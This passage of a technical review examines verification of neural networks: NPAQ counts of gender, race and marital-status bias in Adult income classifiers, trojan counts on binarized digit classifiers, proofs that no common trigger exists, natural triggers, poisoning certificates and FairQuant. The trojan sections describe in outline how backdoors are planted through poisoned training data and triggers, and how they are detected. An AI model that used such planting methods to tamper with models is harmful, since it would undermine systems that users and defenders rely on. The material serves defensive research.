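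The totals in the table are a second check. They range from 98.40% to 103.05%, and errors close to a factor of 1.8 would usually have pushed them much further from 100%. This is good evidence that the "same" column is accurate, because it makes up most of each total, but weaker evidence for the small shares. If the true value of the 2.07% share were 3%, the total would change by less than one percentage point. Errors can also cancel. The total for gender in architecture 2 is 100.21%, although the rerun suggests that one of its three parts is about 1.6 points too high.

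Six comparisons remain undecided. In all six, the higher and lower estimates differ by at least 2.77 percentage points, so a random sample of about 26,500 pairs, accurate to within one point, could probably settle them with little computation.

### The direction for marital status

The study's text and table are inconsistent about the effect of marital status. According to the text, a change from married to divorced moves predictions from low to high in all four networks. In the table, predictions rise in at most 4.37% of pairs and fall in 10.78% to 21.93%.

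A change in the definitions may explain the conflict. In their preprint, Baluta and colleagues defined the "greater than" query as a high prediction for the first person and a low one for the second. Under that definition, the sentence about marital status is correct, but the statements about gender and race are wrong. The conference version reversed the definition, so that "greater than" means the prediction is higher for the second person. The statements about gender and race then fit the table, but the sentence about marital status doesn't. Baluta kept both the new definition and the sentence about marital status in the 2023 thesis.

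The counts from the reruns, which Baluta and colleagues label as changes from at most $50,000 to more than $50,000, help settle the matter. At the default tolerance, the counts for architecture 2 are about 9.9 × 10¹⁶ for marital status, 4.9 × 10¹⁷ for race and 1.6 × 10¹⁸ for gender. Dividing each count by its share in the "higher" column gives the number of pairs, and multiplying that by the number of values the feature can take gives the number of possible people. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the data, lists seven marital statuses, five races and two sexes. With the "higher" column, all three features give about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ people, whereas the "lower" column gives three very different totals.

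The "higher" column therefore contains the changes from low to high, and the sentence about marital status is probably a mistake. Divorce lowers the predicted income much more often than it raises it. The table's heading would be wrong instead if the constraints file for marital status used in the experiment had the two values in reverse order. In the released code, *NPAQ* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019), the user supplies this file separately.

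### People who could not exist

The 1.7 × 10¹⁹ possible people amount to about two billion for every person alive. There would be 2⁶⁶, or 7.4 × 10¹⁹, without the constraints that exclude unused codes. Race, for example, has five categories but takes three bits, which leaves three codes unused. The tool's project page, *NPAQ*, lists such constraints for marital status, occupation, relationship and race. Each constraint applies to a single feature, so none excludes an impossible combination of valid values, and the count includes people who serve in the armed forces and have never worked. The data also record schooling twice, as a level and as a number, and the numbering of the features suggests that the researchers kept both. If so, many of the possible people have conflicting values for education.

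Changing one feature at a time creates further contradictions. The relationship field has six values, including "Husband" and "Wife", and stays the same when sex is changed. A plain count weights all six values equally, so a third of the gender pairs contain a female husband or a male wife. Half of the marital-status pairs are also inconsistent, because a third contain a divorced husband or wife and another sixth contain a married person whose relationship is "Unmarried".

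In *FairLay-ML*, Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) measured how often this kind of test gives the wrong answer. They took 100 random test cases for an income classifier trained on the Adult data, changed only the person's sex, and then adjusted related features by hand to see whether the result held. One case was a Black male cleaner, listed as a husband, who worked 80 hours a week. Changing his sex alone lowered the predicted income, but changing "Husband" to "Wife" as well restored it.

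The simple test wrongly flagged 20.4% of the cases that were fair after adjustment and missed 27.5% of those that were unfair. With 100 cases, these percentages are only possible if there were ten false alarms among 49 fair cases and 14 misses among 51 unfair ones. The test therefore flagged 47 cases when the correct number was 51. It was wrong about 24 cases, but its total was nearly right because the two kinds of error mostly cancelled out. Linked features may distort a count less than they distort judgements about individuals, but one small sample checked by hand is weak evidence.

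Researchers have two main remedies. One is to exclude unrealistic people. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) acknowledges that unrealistic pairs can exaggerate discrimination, and suggests rules such as "nobody below a certain age is married." The other is to change the linked features too, as *Fairness Invariants* (2026) does in some of its tests. NPAQ could apply either remedy by adding constraints to its formula.

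Deciding which features are linked is harder. When Yu and colleagues had 17 students construct comparable people of the other sex, the students disagreed about whether someone who is separated can still be a husband or wife, and whether changing the native country makes two people too different to compare.

The choice also affects what the count measures. The gender query changes sex alone, so it measures only whether the network uses the sex field itself. A network that ignores that field but predicts higher incomes for husbands than for wives gets a perfect score. Changing "Husband" to "Wife" at the same time as sex reveals the bias.

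### Why count them anyway

The main argument for covering so many possible people is that a test set can miss bias. The Adult data contain fewer than 50,000 of the 1.7 × 10¹⁹ possible people, and a network in use will be applied to people unlike any of them. Yu and colleagues generate test cases outside the data set for this reason. Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) found that formal verification and fairness measures computed on data can give different results for how much a bias-reducing training method has improved Adult classifiers. They recommend using verification when choosing between models. Their finding shows that the choice of measure matters, but not which measure better predicts unfair treatment in practice.

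Going beyond the test set does not require a formula, however. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) describes Themis, an earlier tool that runs a system on generated inputs to measure how often it discriminates across the input space. The survey notes that random generation can find few discriminatory inputs, but that would not be a problem here, because more than one pair in ten gets different decisions in all four networks, by NPAQ's estimates.

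The 0.00% in the table is the one result that sampling could not match. If the count was exactly zero, the solver proved that none of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ pairs exists in which architecture 1 raises its prediction when a married person becomes divorced. But the published figure is rounded to two decimals, so the count could be as high as 10¹⁴.

### Same data, different directions

The direction of each change shows whether a network favours one group or is merely inconsistent. For architecture 3, changing female to male alters the decision in about 21% of pairs, but the changes to a favourable decision nearly balance the changes to an unfavourable one. The difference between the shares of pairs that change in each direction equals the difference between men's and women's rates of favourable decisions, with all profiles weighted equally. The rate for women is only 2.8 percentage points higher,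 so the network comes close to demographic parity even though it treats a fifth of the pairs unequally. Architecture 2 changes its decision in only slightly more pairs, about 25%, but its rate for men is 12 points higher than for women.

By the same calculation, architecture 1 favours men by 7 points and architecture 4 favours women by 4. For race, architecture 2 favours black people by 6 points, while the other three favour white people by 4 to 12.

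Some of these reversals may be due to errors in the estimates. For architecture 4 to favour men, both of its gender estimates would have to be wrong by about a third, in opposite directions. This is unlikely if errors are usually 10% or less. For architecture 3, errors of about 14% would be enough, so its direction is less certain.

Baluta and colleagues do not explain why networks trained on the same data differ. Training is partly random and only loosely constrains what a network does on most possible inputs, so small differences in the weights could change the direction of a bias. The direction for marital status is the same in all four networks, perhaps because the data contain a strong pattern that every network learns. The networks also differ in architecture, and with only one of each kind, the results cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of chance. Training each architecture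 several times from different random starting points and repeating the counts would separate the two effects.

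## Digit classifiers with a known trigger

For the trojan part of the 2019 study, Baluta and colleagues planted trojans in networks that classify handwritten digits, so they knew both the trigger and the target label. For each network, they used NPAQ to estimate the share of all possible pictures with the trigger that get the target label, and compared it with the attack success rate on test pictures.

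### The sixty networks

The pictures come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers shrank each picture to 10 by 10 pixels and made every pixel black or white, so each network takes 100 binary inputs. It assigns one of ten labels. They used the same four architectures as in the income experiment and five target labels (0, 1, 4, 5 and 9).

The attack adapts a published method. In outline, it retrains a network to give the target label to pictures that contain the trigger and the correct label to all others. The researchers saved each network after 1, 10 and 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. Four architectures, five target labels and three snapshots make 60 networks.

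The trigger occupies four pixels and leaves 96 free, so each count covers 2⁹⁶ pictures, or about 7.9 × 10²⁸. NPAQ finished 55 of the 60 counts within 24 hours. All five failures were in architecture 4, four of them after the first epoch.

### Counted share and test success

The table below shows the results after 30 epochs. Each cell contains the counted share followed by the success rate on test pictures, both in percent.

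| Target label | Architecture 1 | Architecture 2 | Architecture 3 | Architecture 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.76 / 68.47 | 9.38 / 59.36 | 8.40 / 76.30 | 4.88 / 60.14 |
| 1 | 42.97 / 67.63 | 8.59 / 51.40 | 21.48 / 60.33 | 0.87 / 78.10 |
| 4 | 2.69 / 69.99 | 0.59 / 37.45 | 4.79 / 62.77 | 0.82 / 82.47 |
| 5 | 7.42 / 39.77 | 9.38 / 54.90 | 18.75 / 79.23 | 25.39 / 11.96 |
| 9 | 0.19 / 77.70 | 0.44 / 42.99 | 1.15 / 46.51 | 1.44 / 74.83 |

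The attack that worked best on test pictures, architecture 4 with target 4, has one of the smallest counted shares. Within architecture 4, the two measures rank the five targets in exactly opposite orders. In architecture 2 the rankings are broadly similar, so the two measures have no consistent relationship.

The two measures also changed differently during retraining. For architecture 1 and target 0, the counted share fell from 39.06% after one epoch to 5.76% after thirty, while test success rose from 50.75% to 68.47%. The share fell and test success rose in eight of the 16 combinations of architecture and target that have a count at both points.

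Baluta and colleagues also checked which of the three snapshots each measure ranked as the best attack. The two measures agreed in 10 of 20 cases, only slightly more than the eight or so expected by chance. The chance figure accounts for the failed counts, which left some combinations with only one or two snapshots to choose from.

Estimation error is too small to explain the gap between the two measures. With NPAQ's default tolerance, an estimate of 0.82% means the true share is between 0.46% and 1.5%, with at least 80% probability. The typical error is probably much smaller, judging by the published figures. One published share, 39.06%, is 50/128. Applying 89 XOR constraints to 96 free pixels leaves a cell of 128 pictures, and the counter reports 39.06% if 50 of them get the target label. All 55 shares fit this pattern, with 36 to 72 hits in a cell whose size is a power of two. Such a count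 has a standard error of about 12% to 17% of the estimate.

### Nearly every picture is noise

A random setting of 96 black-and-white pixels looks like television static. Nobody knows how many of the 2⁹⁶ possible pictures a person would recognize as a digit, but even 10²⁰ of them would be only about one picture in 800 million. The counted share would then be the same to two decimal places whether the trojan worked on every digit or on none.

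The count therefore measures how far the trigger's effect extends to pictures unlike any digit, not how dangerous the trojan is in a system that reads digits. In her thesis, Baluta concludes that an attack meant to capture as many inputs as possible will fail on most triggered inputs outside the test distribution. The counts support this, since only one of the 55 shares exceeds 50%. But an attacker who wants a machine to misread digits doesn't need the trigger to work on static.

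Behaviour on noise can still help a defender. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, planted a trojan by adding a small x-shaped patch to half of the zeros in a training set and relabelling them as ones. They then fed noise to the trained network and averaged the pictures it put in each class. The averages showed where the patch was. *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (2020) also detects trojans this way, but adds noise of varying strength to images. Both methods use much more detail about the network's response to noise than a single count of target labels provides.

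The count would be more relevant if it weighted pictures by how likely they are to occur, which Baluta and colleagues mention as a future extension. It could also be restricted to pictures close to real digits. For instance, one could stamp the trigger on a test picture and let up to five of the other 96 pixels change. This gives about 65 million variants for each test picture, few enough to check one by one.

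### The missing baseline

Even a network without a trojan gives the target label to some inputs with the trigger, as in the eight-row example. If it used all ten labels equally often on noise, it would give the target label to 10% of these inputs. Of the 55 counted shares, 32 are below 10%. Taken alone, these 32 shares would suggest that the trojan made the target label less common, even in networks where it worked on most test digits.

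The baseline is probably not an even 10%, however. Borji and Lin fed a million noise images to an untampered MNIST network with 99.2% test accuracy, and it labelled most of them "8". The other nine labels shared less than half of the images, or under 6% each on average. Their network was not binarized, and their images were larger and not limited to black and white, so "8" may not dominate in the 2019 networks. Their result still shows that a network can be very accurate on digits and strongly favour one label on noise.

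The trojan counts suggest a similar preference. Across all finished counts, the average share is 24% for target 1 and 20% for target 5, but only 5% for target 4 and 3% for target 9. The clearest case is architecture 4 with target 5. The attack seems to have failed there, since test success was between 8% and 12% at all three snapshots. A network with no trojan would score about as well if the test set included pictures of the target digit, because roughly one digit in ten is a 5. Yet the counted shares are between 14% and 25%, so the network probably labels a lot of noise as "5" with or without the trigger.

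Baluta and colleagues did not publish counts for the same networks before the attack, so readers cannot tell how much of each share is due to the trojan.

The same problem affects attack success rates on test data. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, studied text classifiers and an attack whose trigger is a writing style, such as that of the Bible or song lyrics. With song lyrics as the trigger, the attack success rate on a hate-speech data set was 90.93% for a trojaned classifier and 90.75% for one trained only on clean data, so the trojan accounted for almost none of the apparent success. A clean classifier can give the target label because rewriting a sentence can change its meaning and make that label correct. The rewritten sentences can also be unlike anything in the training data, as noise pictures are. The baseline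 was much lower for an older attack that inserts a fixed trigger into the text. On a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, that attack succeeded 100% of the time with the trojaned classifier and 8.92% with the clean one.

Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the two rates.

### Counting the pictures that the trigger changes

A more direct measure is the share of inputs whose label changes to the target when the trigger is added. Computing it requires two copies of the same network, as in the fairness queries, with the trigger in place of the protected attribute. Let f be the network, M the set of trigger pixels, tⱼ the value that the trigger requires at pixel j, and ℓ the target label. The query counts the pictures x for which a second picture x′ meets four conditions:

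- x′ⱼ = tⱼ for every pixel j in M
- x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every other pixel
- f(x) ≠ ℓ
- f(x′) = ℓ.

The first two conditions make x′ a copy of x with the trigger stamped on it, so each x has exactly one x′. All 100 pixels of x are free, so the count covers 2¹⁰⁰ pictures. One picture in 16 already contains the four-pixel trigger, and stamping it changes nothing, so the share can be at most 93.75%.

This measure excludes every picture that the network would give the target label even without the trigger. Subtracting the share of target labels without the trigger from the share with it would be less informative, because the difference equals the share of pictures whose label changes to the target minus the share whose label changes away from it. A trigger that changes many labels in both directions could therefore appear to do nothing.

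Researchers already use test-set versions of the two-copy measure. *DHBE* (2023), which presents a method for removing trojans, defines attack success as the fraction of test inputs that switch to the target class when the trigger is added, counting only inputs from other classes that the network classifies correctly without the trigger. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) also counts only inputs that the trojaned network gets right before the trigger is added, to exclude unrelated errors.

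Dividing NPAQ's two-copy count by the number of pictures that do not already have the target label would give a similar rate. The errors in the two counts can compound, so a smaller ε would be advisable.

The two-copy query can miss changes made by an attack. In the eight-row example, the original network always outputs the target label when the trigger is absent, so adding the trigger can never change an output to the target. The query returns zero before and after the attack, even though the attack changed one output. Catching that change requires a query that runs the original and tampered networks on the same triggered input and counts the inputs for which only the tampered network outputs the target label. NPAQ allows several networks in one query, but the user must have a copy of the network from before the attack.

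Adding four pixels can also change the label in a network that has no trojan. In the study's robustness tests, trojan-free networks of the four architectures misclassified an average of 16% to 24% of the pictures that differed from a test digit in exactly four pixels. Only some of those errors would produce any particular label, but the two-copy count still needs a comparison with either a clean network or other four-pixel patterns in the same network.

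It is unclear whether NPAQ could compute these counts in reasonable time. It finished all 36 two-copy fairness queries, but those networks had 66 inputs and two labels. The digit networks are larger, and some were too hard to count even with one copy.

### Who could use such a count

Baluta and colleagues suggest that attackers could use the count to make a trojan work on as many inputs as possible, but few attackers would need to. An attacker usually cares about the inputs the system will really receive, and a test set gives a quicker and more relevant measure of success on those. A count over all inputs would mainly help someone who expects to attack a system with inputs quite unlike its training data.

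A defender can use the count only after finding the trigger, perhaps in a poisoned training example. The defender might then retrain the network to remove the trojan and want to know whether the repair also works outside the test set. To find out, the defender could take the two-copy count before and after the repair and compare it with that of a clean network. A count of zero after the repair would be stronger evidence than any test result, because it would prove that adding the trigger never changes a label to the target. But the count may not reach zero, since even clean networks are sensitive to a few pixels. If ordinary pictures rarely contain the trigger, a simpler defence is to reject any picture that does.

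Later research seems to have done little with trojan counts. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2020) submitted their formulas, including those for trojans, as benchmarks for model counters, and the public version of *NPAQ* still supports the trojan query. Baluta's 2023 thesis reports the same 60 results as the original study. Zhang and colleagues gave robustness and interpretability as the main applications of their exact counter. The closest recent work may be *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), which approximates the set of inputs that lead to a given output. It uses this method to certify image classifiers, including those for traffic signs and house numbers, against patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels. But those patches are attacks on ordinary networks and involve no planted trigger.

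All of these counts require a known trigger, which a defender with a suspicious network usually doesn't have. The defender then has to find out whether any pattern forces the target label on all inputs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) formalizes this as a yes-or-no question.

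## Proving that no common trigger exists

A trojan can be dangerous without working on every input, so a defender may instead set a minimum success rate θ and look for any trigger that reaches it. Let a trigger τ be a pattern together with its position, and let x[τ] be the picture x with that trigger stamped on it. For a network f and target label ℓ, the question is whether some τ of a given size satisfies

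(share of pictures x with f(x[τ]) = ℓ) ≥ θ.

The network f from the eight-row table has six possible triggers that fix a single input. With target label 1, setting x₃ to 1 works for three of the four combinations of the other two inputs. Setting x₁ or x₂ to 1 works for two, setting either of them to 0 works for one, and setting x₃ to 0 works for none. The best trigger therefore has a success rate of 75%, which is enough for θ = 0.7 but not for θ = 0.8.

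Trying every trigger soon becomes impossible as the number of possible pixel values grows. A 3×3 patch of black and white pixels has 512 patterns and can be placed in 676 positions on a 28×28 picture. That makes about 346,000 triggers, few enough to try each one on a test set. With 256 shades of grey, there are about 4.7 × 10²¹ patterns for each position.

### Why the search makes counting harder

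Complexity theorists study this combination of searching and counting as the *E-MAJSAT* problem. The problem is to decide whether a logical formula has a setting of its first k variables for which most settings of the remaining variables satisfy it. For a trojan trigger, the first k variables are the trigger's pixels and the others are the rest of the picture. As *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* explains, the problem becomes ordinary satisfiability if k is the total number of variables, and a pure majority count if k is zero. For values of k in between, a solver has to search for a good setting of the first k variables and check it by counting how many settings of the rest satisfy the formula.

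E-MAJSAT is complete for the class NP^PP, which means it is as hard as any problem in which checking even one proposed solution requires counting. *NP^#P = ∃PP and other remarks about maximized counting* (2022) proves the same result when the threshold is a given number instead of one half, so that the question is whether some setting brings the count up to that number.

Wurm analyses a stricter version, in which the trigger must work on every input. For ReLU networks and pixels with finitely many possible values, this problem is one level above ordinary robustness checking in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes. Unless part of that hierarchy collapses, a method that makes only a limited number of calls to an ordinary verifier cannot always find the answer. A theorem of Toda's, cited in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (2011), implies that a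 limited number of calls to an exact counter would always be enough for Wurm's version. Nobody knows whether that is true for the version with a share θ.

Sampling removes only part of the difficulty. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies whether a small set of inputs, held at their current values, determines a classifier's decision with at least a given probability. This problem is also NP^PP-complete. If borderline probabilities don't matter, random sampling can replace the counting, but finding the smallest such set remains hard even to approximate. Similarly, a defender can measure the success rate of one trigger with little compute, but measuring every trigger is infeasible.

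### Testing a few pictures at a time

In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) draw K random pictures and try to prove that no single patch, at any position, sends all K to the target label. This avoids measuring triggers one by one. They then repeat the attempt with new draws.

A trigger with success rate θ fools all K pictures in a random draw with probability θᴷ. If such a trigger exists, the share of draws that are safe from every patch is at most 1 − θᴷ. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, θᴷ is 0.59, so at most 41% of draws can be safe. If the true share of draws that the method can prove safe is above 41%, no trigger with a success rate of 90% or more exists. Failed proofs cannot make a network look safer than it is, because the method counts them as if a trigger had been found.

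The method uses a sequential test to decide when it has enough draws. With Pham and Sun's settings, the test decides whether the share of provable draws is about 42% or about 40%. After each draw, it updates the ratio of the results' likelihood under the 40% hypothesis to their likelihood under the 42% hypothesis. Every proved draw multiplies the ratio by 0.952, and every failed proof multiplies it by 1.034. The test stops with the answer "safe" when the ratio falls to 1/99 and with "unknown" when it rises to 99. These limits keep the chance of error at about 1% in each direction.

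In Pham and Sun's example, a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons, the test took 95 rounds for target label 0. That is the minimum, so all 95 proofs must have succeeded. Label 2 took the most rounds, 188. By the same arithmetic, 133 of its proofs (71%) succeeded and 55 failed, so the success rate was still far above 41%.

The minimum number of rounds depends on θ and K:

| Success rate to rule out (θ) | Pictures per draw (K) | Provable draws needed | Minimum rounds |
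|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 41% | 95 |
| 90% | 10 | 65% | 150 |
| 80% | 5 | 67% | 155 |
| 80% | 10 | 89% | 206 |

The test is slower than necessary when nearly every proof succeeds. It needs 95 rounds because it has to distinguish 42% from 40%. But if a 90% trigger existed, six draws of five pictures would all be provably safe less than 0.5% of the time, so six successes in a row would already be strong evidence against such a trigger.

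### Proving that one draw is safe

For each position of the patch, the method lets the nine covered pixels take any value from black to white and keeps the rest of the picture fixed. It then calculates lower and upper bounds for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the scores for the ten labels. The bounds are deliberately loose so that they always contain every value the neuron could take. If the highest possible score for the target label is below the lowest possible score for some other label, no patch at that position can make the network choose the target label for this picture. One such picture rules out the position for the whole draw.

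Often each picture has some patch that produces the target label, but no single patch works for all of them. Suppose the trigger is a single pixel with brightness between 0 and 1. One picture gets the target label only if the pixel is brighter than 0.7, and another only if it is darker than 0.4. No value works for both, but a method that checks each picture separately can never prove this. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) makes the same point about perturbations in general. Pham and Sun therefore keep the bounds as linear constraints on the shared patch pixels and have a solver look for one patch that satisfies them for all K pictures.

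If no such patch exists, the position is safe. If the solver finds one, it may be an artefact of the loose bounds, so the method tests it on the actual network. If the patch fails there, an optimizer searches for one that works. If the optimizer finds none, the position remains undecided and the proof for the draw is incomplete.

K, the number of pictures per draw, is a compromise. With only one picture, some patch usually works as a trigger and the proof fails. With thousands, each proof takes too long and nearly every draw has to be provable.

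### Results on digit classifiers

Pham and Sun first tested the proof step alone on 51 digit classifiers trained on clean MNIST data. For each network and each of the ten target labels, they took the first 100 test pictures, removed those that the network misclassified or already gave the target label, and tried to prove that no single 3×3 patch worked on all the rest. They succeeded in 455 of 510 cases (89%). The guarantee is weak because a patch is ruled out if it fails on even one picture. A trigger that works on 95% of pictures would work on every picture in a random set of about 90 only about 1% of the time.

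The full test gives a stronger guarantee but takes much longer. Pham and Sun ran it on six small networks with ten target labels and the four settings in the table above, for a total of 240 tasks. The best results came from the easiest setting, θ = 0.9 and K = 5, where the test ruled out triggers for all ten labels in three networks and for nine labels in a fourth. For a network with five layers of 50 tanh neurons, the average running time equalled the ten-hour limit in all four settings, so all 40 of its tasks must have timed out.

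To test whether the method could find real trojans, Pham and Sun trained 45 more networks on poisoned data, with a white 3×3 square in one corner of 20% of the pictures. The search recovered the exact square in all 33 networks where the attack had worked. In the other 12, either the network gave every picture the target label or the trigger worked on less than 80% of pictures. The test was easier than real use, however, because Pham and Sun used the known trigger to select pictures on which it worked. A defender wouldn't know the trigger, and so would have to search with some pictures on which it fails.

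### Triggers that nobody planted

The search also found triggers in one of the clean networks, which has three layers of ten tanh neurons. For target labels 2 and 5, it found patches that work on at least 80% of the test pictures. Pham and Sun suggest that these are *universal adversarial perturbations*, single changes that make even an untampered network misclassify most pictures.

In the eight-row example, the untampered network f relies on x₃ and outputs 0 whenever x₃ = 0, so setting x₃ to 0 is a perfect trigger for label 0.

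Large networks have such triggers too. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained networks from the internet and found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every network. In VGG16, a standard image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sends 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs to one class. In a classifier of film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flips the result for 90% of the test samples. The researchers attribute these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data.

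Neither a high success rate nor a small trigger therefore proves tampering. The VGG16 patch has about a fifth of the area of a planted trigger that Tao and colleagues use for comparison. To attribute a trigger to an attacker, an investigator would need other evidence, such as poisoned training examples or tests showing that the best triggers in comparable clean networks succeed much less often.

Natural triggers may also cause false alarms. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report on a US government research programme in which several teams built trojan detectors. Over 12 rounds of testing, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged 126 of 1,730 clean networks, or 7%. Reese and colleagues caution that the false alarms alone do not show that these networks have natural triggers.

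Wurm suggests another reason why searches find triggers in clean networks. Many search methods let a pixel take any value, including values that no real picture can contain. Wurm constructs a network whose input pixels should be 0 or 1, and in which a value of one half suppresses the evidence both for and against a feature. The search then finds a "trigger" that nobody could use. Pham and Sun's method also lets pixels vary continuously, but this cannot make a "safe" answer wrong, because the continuous range includes every real shade. Any trigger it finds should be rounded to real shades and tested again.

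Someone who only wants to use the network safely has little reason to care whether a trigger was planted or arose naturally, because an attacker can exploit either kind equally well. A proof that no trigger exists rules out both.

### What a "safe" answer covers

Each proof applies to a patch of a given size that covers the same place on every picture, and the method tries all possible places. The user can cover an irregular shape by choosing a square large enough to contain it, but the result may then be inconclusive. Pham and Sun say that the method could also handle a trigger blended into the picture if the blending strength is known. The method does not generally handle triggers that vary from picture to picture, such as artificial reflections.

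The success rate is calculated only on test pictures, which avoids the problem that most of the 2⁹⁶ pictures in the 2019 trojan counts are noise. But the guarantee then applies only to pictures like those in the test set. It also depends heavily on θ. After 30 epochs, 19 of the 20 trojans that Baluta and colleagues planted in 2019 had test success rates below 80%. A proof with θ = 0.8 would not rule out attacks of that strength, although many of them worked on more than half of the test pictures.

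### Counting the pictures that one change can fool

Later work on shared perturbations more directly bounds the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly. In *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) consider adding the same change to every picture, where the change can affect all pixels but each only by a small amount. For each picture, they calculate a lower bound on how far the correct label's score stays above the others, as a linear function of the shared change. A solver then looks for the change that leaves the fewest pictures provably correct, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that set of pictures under any such change.

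Treating the change as shared raised the guaranteed accuracy of one digit classifier from 69% to about 79%, for changes of up to 6/255 of the brightness range. Zeng and colleagues also extended the result from a sample to all pictures from the same source. With 1,000 sampled pictures, they had at least 90% confidence that accuracy under any such change exceeds 84.73%.

This minimum accuracy also limits how often a trigger can force a wrong target label. But the method gives little information about ordinary patches, which can turn a black pixel white. For changes that large, Zeng and colleagues found no difference between the guarantees for poisoned and clean networks. One could combine the two approaches by confining the change to a 3×3 patch and having the solver find the largest number of pictures that any one patch might fool. That would give an upper limit on the success rate for the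 whole sample instead of a yes-or-no answer for each draw, but the loose bounds might make the limit too high to be useful.

Banerjee and Singh tighten the bounds by adjusting them for all pictures together in every layer. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) aims to make such proofs easier by changing how the network is trained.

### Certificates against poisoned training data

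A different kind of guarantee limits what an attacker can achieve by altering the training data. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) treats training and prediction as one function of the training set and the picture to be classified. It adds random noise to both, trains many classifiers on the noisy data, and takes a vote among their predictions. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, no small enough change to the training data and the picture can alter the result. *RAB* (2020) also trains on many noisy copies of the data and derives guarantees for two types of noise.

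These certificates apply to individual predictions made by a vote of many networks, so they cannot establish whether a downloaded network contains a trigger. They also require the training data and control over training. Pham and Sun note that the smoothing method from 2020 could certify only two-pixel triggers, on a two-layer network with two labels and inputs rounded to 0 or 1. The added noise can lower accuracy on clean data.

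Researchers have since removed some of these limitations. *PECAN* (2023) gives certificates that hold with certainty instead of with high probability. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a method for standard, unmodified training that is sound and complete, meaning that it certifies every safe case and no vulnerable ones. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) are among the papers that link these guarantees to differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the result.

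*CBD* (2023) presents a trojan detector that is guaranteed to raise an alarm if the trigger meets stated conditions on its size and on how reliably it works. If the detector raises no alarm, the network may still contain a trigger that falls outside those conditions.

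## Proving fairness region by region in standard networks

The layer-by-layer bounds that Pham and Sun used to rule out triggers can also prove that a network treats two groups alike, one block of possible people at a time. These bounds work on standard networks, which have real-number weights and which NPAQ cannot translate into a formula. The sizes of the blocks proved fair add up to a certified fraction, a guaranteed minimum for the share of possible people the network treats fairly.

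### Two intervals for each block

The toy hiring network that Kim and colleagues use as an example shows how their tool, FairQuant, arrives at such proofs. The network has three inputs: an interview score s from 1 to 5, a gender g (0 for women and 1 for men), and years of experience y from 0 to 5. Its two hidden neurons replace negative totals with zero:

h₁ = max(0, 2s + 0.5g + 1.2y)

h₂ = max(0, −0.2s + 0.7g + 0.4y)

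The applicant gets the job if the output, 0.2h₁ − h₂, is above zero. Five scores and six levels of experience make the 30 pairs.

FairQuant starts with all 30 pairs as one block. It sets g to 0 and calculates an interval that must contain the output for every woman in the block, then does the same for men with g = 1. Three results are possible:

- If both intervals are above zero, or both are below, the whole block is fair.
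- If one interval is above zero and the other is below, every pair in the block is unfair.
- If either interval contains zero, the block is undecided.

Simple interval arithmetic gives loose bounds. For women, h₁ lies between 2 and 16 and h₂ between 0 and 1.8, which puts the output between −1.4 and 3.2. But the lowest h₁ requires no experience and the highest h₂ requires five years, so no applicant has both. FairQuant avoids much of this error by keeping the bounds as formulas in s and y for as long as possible. The interval for women narrows to between −0.2 and 2.64, and the interval for men is between −0.8 and 2.37.

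Both intervals contain zero, so FairQuant splits the block. For each feature, it multiplies the largest effect one unit could have on the output by the feature's range, then splits on the feature with the largest product. This is the interview score, at 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, compared with 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 for experience. For scores of 4 and 5, the output is between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.00 and 2.36 for men. Everyone in this block gets the job, which proves fairness for 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. The next split separates the applicants with a score of 3 and proves another six pairs fair, for a total of 60%.

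Six of the other 12 pairs are unfair, which is easy to check by hand. In each of the six, the woman gets the job and the man does not. This happens when the score is 1 and experience is up to three years, or when the score is 2 and experience is four or five years. The true fair share is therefore 80%, which FairQuant could reach with a few more splits.

### Results for 32 networks

Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant on networks trained on four data sets, weighting every possible person equally. The Bank data are about whether a client will accept an offer, the German data about credit risk, and the COMPAS data about whether a defendant will reoffend.

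| Data and protected attribute | Networks | Hidden neurons | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, age | 8 | 18–300 | 83.65–96.44% | 0% | 0.4–71 seconds |
| German, age | 5 | 9–124 | 32.67–99.80% | 0% | 0.3–32 seconds |
| Adult, gender | 12 | 10–200 | 19.12–91.13% | 0% | 0.9 seconds–8 minutes |
| COMPAS, race | 7 | 24–10,000 | 97.27–98.23% | 1.76–2.72% | 0.01–101 seconds |

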